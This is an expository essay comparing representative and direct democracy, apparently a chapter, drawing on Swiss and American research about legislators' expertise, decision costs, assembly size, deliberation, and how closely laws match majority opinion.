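Representatives are better placed than voters to study a bill. They have staff, officials to question and years of practice, and most parliaments divide the work among committees, so some members know each subject well. The other members rely on them. Swiss members of parliament follow their party's recommendation 94% of the time, so most of them are voting by cue too. Their cue is better than the ones voters usually get, because a member can question the colleague who studied the bill and will find out later whether the advice was good.

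People with access to information don't always use it. Before the US Senate voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, senators could read a 92-page intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons. According to a 2004 report in the Washington Post, no more than six read beyond the five-page summary. The full text set out some agencies' doubts in more detail.

Expertise doesn't remove ordinary errors of judgement. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave the same decision problems to 656 legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The legislators were more likely than the citizens to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer an option because it was the status quo.

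Representatives often misjudge what their constituents want, which delegates need to know for every vote and trustees need to know to keep their seats. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023) asked politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public opinion on a range of policies. The politicians made large errors, often got the majority's position wrong, and did hardly any better than ordinary citizens. In the United States, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were. Like the errors Caplan found in voters, this one is systematic, so a larger parliament wouldn't cancel it out.

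Popular votes may help representatives judge their constituents' opinions more accurately. In *Does Direct Democracy Enhance Politicians' Perceptions of Constituents' Opinions?*, Helfer, Wäspi and Varone (2021) surveyed 4,677 Swiss citizens about proposals such as raising the pension age to 67 or buying new fighter jets. They then asked 97 members of parliament what share of their district agreed with each proposal. Members were more accurate on proposals that had already gone to a popular vote, especially if the result had been close. Part of the reason may be that issues that reach a vote are better known anyway. But the results by canton also give members a free and very large opinion poll, which representatives elsewhere don't have.

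Some of representatives' errors come from the people who supply their expertise. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior staff in the US Congress and found that they misjudged what constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. Members of the Swiss parliament can hold paid posts in companies and associations that have an interest in the laws they are writing, which gives them practical knowledge of an industry and a reason to favour it.

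Lobbyists can also spend money on a referendum, but they have to do it in public. California's insurers and their allies spent more than $60 million in 1988, and Proposition 103 passed despite their advertisements against it. Their spending helped make the industry's position one of the most useful facts a voter could know. The same industry would have to convince far fewer people in a committee, and most voters would never hear its position.

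## How much time and discussion does each system need?

If 10,000 citizens each speak for five minutes about a new bridge, the meeting lasts 833 hours, or more than 100 working days. If they elect 25 delegates who each speak for five minutes, it takes about two hours. Since everyone also has to listen, the citizens' meeting uses 8.3 million hours of people's time and the delegates' meeting uses 52. Doubling the number of people doubles the length of the meeting and quadruples the total hours spent.

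Modern direct democracy avoids this by dropping the meeting. Citizens read, talk to whomever they like, and vote. This takes much less time, but the total can still be large. If 2.5 million Swiss voters each spend an hour on one question, they spend as much time as the 246 members of the federal parliament would in five years of full-time work.

### The price of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock built a theory of voting rules around costs like these in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined someone choosing a rule for a group without knowing which decisions it will face. This person weighs external costs, the harm that other people's decisions may do, against decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, external costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because anyone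 can veto a harmful proposal. Decision costs rise at the same time, and the best rule is the one with the lowest total of the two.

Suppose ten households share a private road, and each decision costs any household left out of the agreement 1,000 francs. If k households must agree, a household has a (10 − k)/10 chance of being left out, so its expected external cost is 100 × (10 − k) francs. Every pair of households in the agreement must also negotiate, and each pair's negotiation costs each of the ten households 15 francs.

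| Households that must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 5 | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| 6 (simple majority) | 400 | 225 | 625 |
| 7 | 300 | 315 | 615 |
| 8 | 200 | 420 | 620 |
| 10 (unanimity) | 0 | 675 | 675 |

The best rule here is seven out of ten, and a simple majority has no special status. If being left out cost 2,000 francs, unanimity would be best. If it cost 400, the best rule would let any three households decide, although one group of three could then order a hedge and another could order its removal. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the model can also favour leaving a matter to private choice, or produce several equally good rules. If each negotiation cost every household 20 francs, for example, requiring five households to agree would be as good as requiring six.

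The example understates the cost of unanimity because it ignores stubbornness. When everyone must agree, each household can refuse until it gets most of the benefit. When only seven must agree, the others can replace a household that asks for too much. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes American towns where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to zoning rules. A builder there needs the consent of 80% of the owners, which is far easier to get than unanimous consent.

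The weakest part of Buchanan and Tullock's model is how it handles inaction. A household whose cellar floods because one neighbour vetoed a drain has also suffered from someone else's choice. Buchanan and Tullock do count lost bargains among decision costs, but readers who think of decision costs as hours spent talking can easily overlook them. Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority rule is best for someone who is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, and who minds a wanted proposal failing as much as an unwanted one passing.

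Buchanan and Tullock treated representation as another way to reduce decision costs. In a group of 100, a simple majority requires 51 people to agree. If every ten people send one representative, six must agree, and if every twenty send one, only three must. But a smaller assembly reflects its voters less faithfully, so external costs rise. They argued that a larger population should seat a smaller share of its members, because agreement gets harder as numbers grow, while the quality of representation depends mostly on the share seated. They considered the decision costs of direct majority voting across the United States so high that representation was worth the added external costs, even though just over a quarter of the voters can then be enough to pass a measure.

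This argument is stronger against large meetings than against referendums. Decision costs in the model are mainly the time and effort of bargaining, and voters in a referendum don't bargain. They read about the issue or copy someone who has, while the people who collect signatures and run campaigns do the organising. So a referendum can take little time and effort for the number of people voting, but it doesn't produce the compromises that bargaining would. Buchanan and Tullock add that people who enjoy politics should count the time it takes as less of a burden.

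### How many representatives?

In *The Size of National Assemblies* (1972), the political scientist Rein Taagepera tried to work out the right size for a parliament by counting the pairs of people who might need to talk, which he called communication channels. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels, so 10,000 citizens have almost 50 million. Representation needs far fewer, because each citizen needs only one channel to a representative, and only the representatives need channels to one another.

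With P politically active citizens and an assembly of A members, there are A(A − 1)/2 communication channels between members and P/A − 1 between each member and their constituents. Taagepera assumed that members work best if they divide their time equally between colleagues and constituents, so he set the two numbers equal. With 55 citizens and five members, both are ten. For larger populations, A is close to the cube root of 2P, which is the cube root of the whole population if half of it is politically active. The formula gives about 22 delegates for a town of 10,000 and 208 for Switzerland, whose National Council has 200 members.

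The data from the 1960s roughly followed this rule, but they included assemblies that did little more than approve their governments' decisions. Communist countries had such large assemblies that the formula gave more than twice as many politically active people as inhabitants. Taagepera suggested that people there had several political roles. A simpler explanation is that an assembly can be any size if it doesn't deliberate.

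The physicist Giorgio Margaritondo (2021), in *Size of National Assemblies*, objected that Taagepera's derivation compares one member's channels to constituents with all the members' channels to one another. Dividing the assembly's channels among its members leaves (A − 1)/2 each, and the best size is then close to the square root of 2P. Under this formula, the 55 citizens would need ten representatives instead of five, and Switzerland would need 3,000. Margaritondo also refitted Taagepera's data without fixing the exponent in advance and got 0.45, closer to a square root than a cube root.

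Taagepera answers that members also have to follow what their colleagues say to each other, according to Inside Science's *Math Could Help Set Right the Sizes of National Legislatures* (2021). He added this to the model in 1989, and the 1972 article already describes members as mostly bystanders to the assembly's discussions. Margaritondo finds this unrealistic, and an assembly of 200 does have 19,900 pairs of members to follow. But members don't talk individually to more than 20,000 active constituents either. Both formulas ignore the parties and committees that keep the number of conversations manageable.

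Margaritondo also criticised the assumption that members divide their time equally, but that assumption matters less. The ACE Project, an online guide to elections, describes the best size as the one that minimises the total number of channels. The sum of A(A − 1)/2 and P/A − 1 is smallest when A is about the cube root of P. With Margaritondo's count, the total is again smallest at the square root of 2P. The choice between a cube root and a square root therefore depends on which conversations a member has to follow.

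In *On the Optimal Number of Representatives*, the economists Emmanuelle Auriol and Robert Gary-Bobo (2012) also derive a square root, but in a different way. They assume that representatives are a random sample of the population, whose job is to reveal what people want. In a simplified version of their model, each citizen loses v/n francs when a sample of n people misjudges the public's wishes, so a population of N loses Nv/n in total. If each representative costs c francs, the combined cost Nv/n + cn is lowest when n is the square root of Nv/c, so a country with 100 times as many people needs only ten times as many representatives.

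Auriol and Gary-Bobo tested their formula on 100 countries and concluded that the United States has too few representatives and that France and Italy have too many. Countries with too many tended to have more red tape, though that correlation doesn't show that the extra representatives cause it. In an earlier version of their paper, they also assumed that people have to make an effort to find out what they themselves want, which is another reason not to ask everyone.

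A random sample of 3,000 Swiss voters would usually estimate the national yes share to within two percentage points, and would almost certainly have given the same four results as the November 2026 ballot. If the only purpose of a referendum were to find out what the majority wants, it would waste a great deal of time. The better reasons for asking everyone are that people have an equal right to decide, and that they may think harder about a question when their vote counts.

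Margaritondo doubts that any such formula can identify the best size for a legislature, because small changes in the exponent change the result so much. For a country of about 617,000 people, changing the exponent by 0.03 changes the size by about 40%. The US House of Representatives has 435 members. The cube-root rule would give it 691, and the square-root rule would give it more than 18,000 unless scaled down.

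Estonia used the cube-root rule when it became independent in 1991. Taagepera recommended 101 seats, a round number near the formula's result, plus one to avoid ties, and said that an error of 20% would make no difference. In 2020 Italians voted by about 70% to 30% to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600. According to Inside Science, the campaign was mostly about salaries and distrust of politicians.

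### How fast is Swiss lawmaking?

Buchanan and Tullock argued that Switzerland, India and the United States were so diverse that agreement would be hard to reach, and that the state should therefore do less there than in Sweden. For Swiss votes between 1996 and 2026, Kläy and colleagues found an average gap of 256 days between parliament's decision and the popular vote, with a range from 88 to 718 days. That average includes initiatives and constitutional amendments. For the roughly 95% of laws that nobody challenges, the main delay after parliament's vote is the 100 days allowed for collecting signatures.

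The referendum once blocked much of what the government wanted. The table, based on Kübler's figures, shows how often voters followed the government. For initiatives, following the government usually means voting no.

| Type of vote | 1848–1900 | 1901–1960 | 1961–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional referendums | 30% | 44% | 68% |
| Mandatory referendums | 48% | 75% | 75% |
| Popular initiatives | 80% | 87% | 91% |
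| All votes | 43% | 69% | 78% |

Part of the overall rise in the government's success rate comes from a change in the mix of votes. Initiatives, which governments nearly always defeat, went from 5 of 58 votes in the first period to 174 of 454 in the last. But with the original mix, the rate would still have risen from 43% to about 73%.

Kübler attributes the improvement to two changes in how the Swiss govern. First, parliament brought opposition parties into the government. The Liberals dominated the early federal state, but parliament began electing Conservatives to the government in the 1890s, after they had used referendums to defeat Liberal laws. It later elected other parties that had shown they could win referendums. Since 1959 the same four parties have almost always governed together, with more than 70% of the vote between them. Second, the government consults parties and interest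 groups before it sends a bill to parliament, and often softens the parts opposed by groups that could force a referendum.

Another cause is probably that laws have become easier to challenge. In 1874 opponents of a law needed 30,000 signatures, about one for every twenty eligible voters. Today they need 50,000, or less than one in a hundred. A group can now force a vote on a law that only a small minority dislikes, and the government should find those votes easier to win. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from consultation, though it doesn't refute Kübler's explanation.

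Maternity insurance shows how long the Swiss process can take. In November 1945 voters approved a constitutional article that told the federal government to introduce it. They then rejected laws to do so in 1987 and 1999, before 55% approved one in 2004, and payments began in July 2005. Parliament was responsible for part of the 60-year wait, since it took decades to produce a law. It's also debatable whether the 1987 and 1999 votes count as delays, since a majority opposed those laws, but mothers who needed the money had to wait longer for it.

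In an emergency, Switzerland can put a law into effect before citizens vote on it. If a majority of all the members in each chamber declares the law urgent, it takes effect at once, for a limited time. Citizens can still demand a referendum, and the law then lapses after a year unless voters have approved it. Parliament passed the Covid-19 Act this way on 25 September 2020, and it came into force the next day. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and 60% of voters approved the law on 13 June 2021, 261 days after parliament passed it. Voters approved later versions in November 2021 and June 2023.

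Direct democracy does not have to slow down urgent decisions, as long as voters accept that they will vote on them afterward. Representative government can also be slow. After Belgium's June 2010 election, its parties took 541 days to form a government. The number of parties that have to agree probably affects speed more than whether citizens have the final vote.

### What discussion can add

A quick vote saves time partly by leaving out discussion. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observes that political philosophers widely consider discussion essential to democracy, while formal theorists have mostly studied how to combine people's existing opinions. In 2003, List and the political theorist John Dryzek tried to connect the two fields by arguing that discussion makes several of the impossibility theorems less of a threat. People who have to defend their views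 to colleagues they will meet again may be less willing to misreport them. Discussion can also reveal how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't show, and bring their preferences closer to the single-peaked pattern that prevents majority cycles.

The point about honesty is plausible for a council but weak for a national electorate, where people vote in secret and nobody will hold them to what they said beforehand. But researchers have tested the claim about single-peaked preferences in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend questioning experts who disagree with each other and talking in small groups, where moderators keep a few people from dominating. The organisers then interview them again.

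List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. For Anna, Bruno and Carla, whose preferences among the bridge, the ferry and doing nothing formed a cycle, the share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties. In simulations, a higher share made a Condorcet winner more likely.

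The share rose after the weekends, especially on issues the public hadn't already debated much and among participants who knew more at the end. It rose even though participants generally didn't come to agree more about what to do. List and colleagues' explanation is that people can agree on what a choice is about while disagreeing about the answer. In their example, participants discussing energy learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then see the choice as one between cost and the environment. Wind power has since become much cheaper, so the example is out of date. Alternatively, participants might just be copying the rankings of politicians they like, but that doesn't explain as well why the share rose more among better-informed participants.

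It is a lot to ask people to agree on what a choice is about when they disagree about exactly that. Someone who sees the town's bridge as a question of taxes and someone who sees it as a question of getting to hospital in time may both be right, and a discussion that makes everyone use one scale could leave out a good reason. Ingham's objection to earlier experiments also applies to some extent, because moving preferences closer to a line isn't the same as removing an actual cycle.

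Discussion can even create a cycle. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing others'. When members gave a lot of weight to their own opinions, discussion tended to make the group's preferences inconsistent. The town's three voters show how a small concession might do this. Suppose Carla had begun by ranking doing nothing first, the ferry second and the bridge last, which would have made the ferry the Condorcet winner. Anna then persuades her that a bridge would at least last longer than a ferry. Carla still ranks doing nothing first, but she now ranks the bridge above the ferry, and that change produces the original cycle.

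### Letting a few citizens discuss for the rest

Democracy Journal describes a deliberative poll that ended with a survey instead of a vote because no public authority was waiting for the result. Some governments have linked discussions among randomly chosen citizens to a referendum. In 2004 British Columbia gathered 160 citizens, who spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required.

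Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a judge in the chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended removing the constitutional ban. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved its removal. Politicians had expected the public to be far less liberal than the assembly, but the referendum suggests that the assembly had judged opinion better than they had. An assembly's work doesn't guarantee approval, however. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on families and care by 67.7% and 73.9%. Another assembly had recommended changes on both subjects, although the government put different wording on the ballot.

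Oregon uses a smaller and cheaper method. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about 20 randomly chosen voters spend several days questioning supporters and opponents of a ballot measure. They write a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments for the official pamphlet sent to every voter. In 2010 the panel voted 21 to 3 against Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some crimes. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than those who didn't. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, perhaps because many voters never read the statement.

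An assembly saves a lot of time. If the Irish assembly's 99 members worked for 15 hours on each of their five weekends, they spent about 7,400 hours in total. If each of the two million or so people who voted in 2018 had done the same, they would have spent about 150 million hours. But other voters get the assembly's conclusion without the learning that led to it. They have to decide whether to trust the assembly, much as they decide whether to trust a party, although the assembly's members were picked by lot and have no seats to defend.

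### When discussion divides people

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who lean the same way tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, an effect called group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it on political questions in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from the same city. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less among themselves.

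Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that discussion can reduce polarisation. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend and found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. These results are compatible with those from Colorado, because Fishkin's groups were politically mixed and had moderators and balanced briefings, while the Colorado groups were designed to be like-minded. Two explanations of polarisation are that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side, and that they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. Both effects are weaker in a mixed group.

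Most political talk is more like the conversations in Colorado, because people choose their friends and their news. Swiss campaigns have some safeguards. Voters receive the full text of each proposal with arguments for and against, radio and television may not carry political advertisements, and Kläy and colleagues describe news coverage as comprehensive and balanced. But the campaigns don't bring voters together with people who disagree with them, so the evidence from deliberative polls can't be used to defend ordinary referendums.

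### Debate in parliament

Members of parliament sit in a room with their opponents and have months to spend on a bill. But they also meet regularly in party groups, which is close to the design of the Colorado experiment. Since Swiss members nearly always vote with their party, most know how they will vote by the time of a floor debate, and the speeches are mainly for the public.

Committees seem better suited to changing minds. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner and colleagues scored parliamentary speeches in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States on criteria such as whether speakers gave reasons and respected opponents' arguments. Speakers were more respectful behind closed doors and in Switzerland, where the main parties govern together. They justified their positions more fully in public. Voters therefore see the reasons but miss much of the persuasion,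 and the most open-minded discussions are the hardest for them to check.

No study has put the same question to a parliament and to a deliberative poll and compared how much each learned, so any ranking of the two is partly guesswork. The randomly chosen citizens in a deliberative poll are probably better at hearing the other side, since they don't have a party to please. Parliaments have more time and expertise, and they can amend a bill when they find a flaw, whereas the text of a referendum is final before the campaign starts.

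## Which system's laws come closer to what the majority wants?

A law is congruent if it matches majority opinion. Researchers also measure the congruence of individual legislators by comparing their votes with what most of their constituents want. Time, expertise and discussion can improve a law without making it more congruent. The result of a yes-or-no referendum is, almost by definition, congruent with the opinion of those who vote. Whole systems are harder to compare, because parliament makes most of the law even in Switzerland, and elected politicians may do what most people want without being forced to.

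### Congruence and responsiveness

Many studies use another measure, responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a line to data from many places. Responsiveness is 1 if legislators are one percentage point more likely to vote for a bill for each extra point of support in their districts, and 0 if opinion makes no difference.

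High responsiveness doesn't guarantee high congruence. The economist John Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives the example of two governments that both have a minimum wage of $11. Citizens under government A want $10, and citizens under government B want $8. Then both groups come to want a dollar more. Government A doesn't respond at all, but its minimum wage is now exactly what its citizens want. Government B responds perfectly by raising its minimum wage to $12, which is still $3 more than its citizens want.

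Matsusaka also checked whether responsiveness and congruence tend to agree in practice, using 33 laws that citizens in ten American states had challenged in a referendum. Across the chambers' votes on these laws, responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence. Responsiveness was highest in the North Dakota senate's 2015 vote to allow corporate dairy and pig farms, but only 36% of senators voted as their districts wanted. This can happen if most districts oppose a law and most members support it anyway, except those from the districts where it is least popular.

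The distinction is central to a dispute about the American states, 24 of which have popular initiatives. In 1996 Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin scored each state on how liberal its citizens and its policies were. They found that initiatives made no difference to how closely policy followed opinion, according to graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Gun behind the door?*. Matsusaka (2001), in *Problems with a methodology used to evaluate the voter initiative*, objected that their method compared responsiveness, which can't show which states give citizens what they want. A state's policies can be much more liberal than its citizens want and still become more liberal as they do.

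Hagen, Lascher and John Camobreco replied that it is reasonable to ask how well opinion predicts policy. They added that polls on specific policies exist only for prominent issues such as the death penalty, not for matters like the exact level of school spending. They were right about the shortage of polls, but how well opinion predicts policy still doesn't measure whether policy matches what the majority wants.

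### How a threat can change a law

Citizens can influence a law without voting on it, because a legislature that expects a challenge may change the law first. Suppose the possible laws on a subject range from 0 to 100, and the status quo is at 20. The median voter's favourite is 50, the legislature's is 90, and every voter prefers whichever law is closer to their own favourite. If citizens cannot intervene, the legislature passes a law at 90.

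If citizens can demand a referendum, the law has to beat the status quo, which is at 20. Voters divide at the point halfway between the two. With a law at 90, that point is 55, and the law fails because most voters' favourite policies are below 55. With a law at 79, the point is 49.5, and the law survives. The legislature can therefore go to just under 80, where the median voter, at 50, is barely better off than under the status quo.

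An initiative gives citizens more power because they can propose the median voter's favourite position, 50, which beats every other position in a vote. The law ends up at 50 whether the legislature passes it or waits for the voters to do so. The table adds three other starting points, with the median voter always at 50.

| Status quo | Legislature's favourite | Law with no popular votes | Law if citizens can veto | Law if citizens can propose |
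|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 90 | just under 80 | 50 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The veto does not help when the status quo is so bad that most voters would rather accept a law that goes too far than stay at 0. It also does not help when the legislature does too little, as in the last row. It works best when the status quo is already close to what the median voter wants.

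Collecting signatures takes effort, which gives the legislature more freedom. Suppose citizens collect them only if they can bring the law more than 10 points closer to the median voter's favourite. In the original case, a veto would replace a law 40 points away with a status quo 30 points away. That is only 10 points closer, so the legislature gets its 90 after all. The initiative still works fairly well, because the legislature can go no further than 60.

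The threat of an initiative can also move a law away from the median voter if nobody is sure what voters want, as Matsusaka and Nolan McCarty showed in 2001. Suppose the law is at 50, where the legislature wants it, and a pressure group wants it at 100. Both think the median voter is equally likely to be at 50 or 70. If the median voter is at 70, the group could win with an initiative at just under 90, so it has an even chance of gaining almost 40 points. If the legislature first moves the law to 60, the group could win only with a proposal under 80, so its expected gain falls to about 10 points. A group that values the cost of a campaign at 10 points would then not run one. The legislature accepts a certain loss of 10 points to avoid an even chance of losing 40. If the median voter was at 50 all along, the threat has made the law less congruent without a vote being held.

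### Ten issues in fifty states

Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, directly measured how often state policy matches majority opinion. He chose ten issues on which a state either has a policy or doesn't, including the death penalty, school prayer and term limits for legislators, so that surveys could show which of the two outcomes the majority preferred. Across the 500 combinations of state and issue, policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The match was best on same-sex marriage, at 88%, because most people then opposed it and most states banned it. It was worst on term limits, at 32%, because most people wanted them and most states didn't have them.

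Laws in states with initiatives matched majority opinion 64% of the time, compared with 54% in other states. After Matsusaka controlled for differences such as population, education and the size of the majority, the gap grew to 18 to 19 percentage points. The simple comparison probably understated the gap because Southern states, few of which have initiatives, matched majority opinion unusually often, at 74%.

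Much of the data came from a survey designed to represent each state, but the rest came from surveys designed to represent only the country as a whole. For about a third of the cases, Matsusaka had to estimate opinion from how liberal the state was overall. These problems matter less than they might because most majorities were large, so even a quite inaccurate survey could identify the majority's side correctly. Some older difference between the states could also have led to both initiatives and congruence. But 18 of the 24 states with initiatives adopted them before 1920, so they can't have been a reaction to recent policies, and adjusting for Western states, where initiatives are most common, made little difference.

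Term limits explain part of the gap, because legislators rarely vote to limit their own careers, while voters can impose limits by initiative. With that issue excluded, the effect of initiatives was smaller but still noticeable. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used similar methods and found that policy matched opinion 48% of the time, with no gain from initiatives. Matsusaka suspects they found no gain because they adjusted for whether a state had term limits. Voters usually introduced term limits by initiative, so the adjustment would remove some of the effect of initiatives. But the same adjustment reduced the effect in Matsusaka's own data by only about a quarter, so the disagreement probably has other causes too.

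Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, tried to separate the effect of voting on initiatives from the effect of the threat of one. On nine issues, states with initiatives were 16 percentage points more likely than others to have the policy the majority wanted. The difference was 35 points where voters had passed an initiative on the issue and 9 points where the initiative was only a threat. Part of the larger figure is almost automatic, since a policy that a majority has just voted for is likely to match majority opinion. Still, in the simplest models a well-informed legislature always gives way to the threat, so initiatives never reach the ballot. Since some do, real legislatures seem to misjudge voters or refuse to give way.

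Failed initiatives also affected policy. States where voters had rejected a conservative proposal were 21 percentage points more likely to have the liberal policy than states without initiatives. Legislators may have learned from these votes what their constituents wanted.

### Legislators who disagree with their districts

When a referendum is held on a law that a legislature has already passed, researchers can compare each legislator's vote with the vote of their constituents. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (online 2025, print 2026) compares 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 such laws with the referendum results in their districts. The legislators had voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time.

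The figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary laws, since people collect signatures against laws they expect voters to reject. Members matched their districts 80% of the time on the 18 laws that voters upheld, and 49% of the time on the 15 that they repealed. Opponents who forced a vote won nearly half the time, but Swiss voters have recently approved more than 70% of challenged laws. Either the Swiss parliament is closer to its voters, or Swiss opponents can challenge laws that most people like because they need fewer signatures to force a vote.

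Members' ideology predicted their votes much better than district opinion did. When a member's ideology and the district's majority favored the same side on a law, the member voted with the district 93% of the time. When they conflicted, the member followed ideology 72% of the time. The table gives Matsusaka's estimates of how likely members were to vote for a law.

| Support for the law in the district | Member ideologically opposed | Member in the middle | Member ideologically in favour |
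|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

A member who liked a law but had 60% of the district against it was more likely to vote for it than a member who disliked it but had 60% of the district in favor. The ideology scores come from members' voting records, so they may already reflect pressure from voters or party leaders. Matsusaka replies that members' scores change little when their constituencies change, and that two US senators from the same state often have very different scores.

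The member and the district were on the same side of politics in about 88% of cases, and this was just as true when they disagreed about the law. The conflicts arose because voters had departed from their usual side on that particular question and the member had not, as when a Republican district supported the minimum wage. This is a real example of the bundling of issues behind Ostrogorski's paradox.

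Some of these votes might have been honest mistakes about public opinion, but in one case that seems impossible. Alaskans passed an initiative that banned hunting wolves from aeroplanes, and less than four years later, in 2000, their legislature passed a law to allow it again, by 14 to 5 in the senate and 27 to 11 in the house. Every member could look up how their constituents had voted on the initiative. Voters then repealed the new law, with majorities against it in 29 of the 40 house districts.

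Fear of losing office didn't seem to make members vote with their districts more often. Members in closely contested seats did so no more often than those in safe ones, and members barred by term limits from running again did so only slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem for Riker's defence of elections, which depends on the threat of removal, although that threat may still discourage laziness or corruption. Elections did produce some agreement between members and their districts in this data, but mostly because voters had chosen like-minded people.

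Money may also pull laws away from public opinion. *Loaded Chambers*, a 2026 study of state gun laws between 2000 and 2024, found that contributions from gun-rights groups led to looser laws where Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers. Contributions from gun-safety groups led to stricter laws where Democrats had the same control. Constituents' views had no detectable effect on changes in the law. Because the study tested whether changes in the law followed opinion, it doesn't show how many of the laws the majority wanted.

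### Why poor representation makes popular votes more useful

Voters' right to overrule politicians makes no difference if the two already agree. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) built a model around this idea in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* and tested it in the 26 Swiss cantons, which vary in how easily voters can force a popular vote.

In the model, a government decides whether to introduce a law, with only a rough idea of how popular it is. Voters then decide whether to challenge the decision, which requires gathering signatures and campaigning. When a large majority disagrees with the government, the government can see that a challenge is likely and gives way. When only a small majority disagrees, a challenge isn't worth the effort, and the government gets what it wants. The right to force a vote therefore helps a large majority more than a small one.

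Leemann and Wasserfallen asked 1,507 voters and 431 cantonal politicians about ten controversial policies, such as smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners. Because a national survey has few respondents in a small canton, they estimated how each type of person, defined by sex, age, education and place of residence, would answer, and used census data to work out how common each type was in each canton. They weighted the politicians' answers by their parties' shares of the cantonal government.

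The results fitted the model. Where government and voters were on the same side, easier access to popular votes had no clear effect on congruence. Where they were on opposite sides, easier access increased congruence, and the effect grew as the gap widened. Congruent cantons might simply have been more willing to adopt these rights, so Leemann and Wasserfallen repeated the analysis using only the variation in access they could trace to cantonal rules in the late 19th century. The pattern remained. The test is still fairly small, as it covers ten policies.

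Whether a canton had voted on the issue in the previous three years made no difference, so the gains seem to come mainly from politicians who expect a challenge and act before it comes. Matsusaka found that American voters got more from passing initiatives than from threatening to pass them. The cantons may differ because a challenge there is easier and more routine, which makes the threat more believable. But Swiss politicians don't simply follow the median voter. *Parties' responsiveness to voters' positions in a direct democratic setting* (Walder and Giger, 2026) found that when a party's supporters and the general electorate disagree, parties give more weight to their supporters.

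Leemann and Wasserfallen expect popular votes to matter less in the United States, because most issues there divide people between left and right, and elections can keep politicians close to voters on such issues. Matsusaka's data suggest that they underestimate how often American voters depart from their usual side. Districts voted with that side on only 62% of the legislators' votes he studied. Laws that provoke a referendum probably divide a party's supporters more often than other laws do, but those are also the laws for which a popular vote is most useful.

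### Whose opinions count?

Policies can match majority opinion and still match some people's opinions more often than others'. Kläy, Portmann and colleagues (2026), in *The (Ir-)Relevance of Demographic Characteristics for Substantive Representation*, compared 54,792 decisions by 927 Swiss members of parliament with surveys of how different groups voted on the same proposals in 270 popular votes between 1992 and 2025.

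Women's representation in parliament was 43 percentage points below men's, but members' decisions matched the majority of women only 2.6 points less often than the majority of men. Highly educated people were overrepresented by 28 points, but their majority got its way in parliament only 1.4 points more often than that of less educated people. Part of the reason must be that most proposals don't divide these groups. If most men and most women support a law, a member's vote matches both majorities or neither.

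Members represented voters of their own sex, age, education, income or type of home area no better than other members did, even on proposals where these groups disagreed strongly. Shared political orientation did matter, since left-wing members voted with left-wing voters much more often than other members did. Members' backgrounds may matter more on some subjects. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that female members responded more strongly than male members to what women wanted on social policy.

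Other evidence suggests that the rich have more influence. *Who represents the poor?* (2019) found that Swiss members of parliament were highly responsive to affluent citizens, though parties differed. This finding and that of Kläy and colleagues can both be true. Suppose a parliament always does what rich people want on 100 questions, and people on middle incomes agree with the rich on 90 of them. The middle-income group gets its way 90 times, although its opinions have no influence. Researchers have argued over the same point in the United States since Martin Gilens found that policy there responded mainly to the affluent, and critics replied that everyone else got what they wanted nearly as often.

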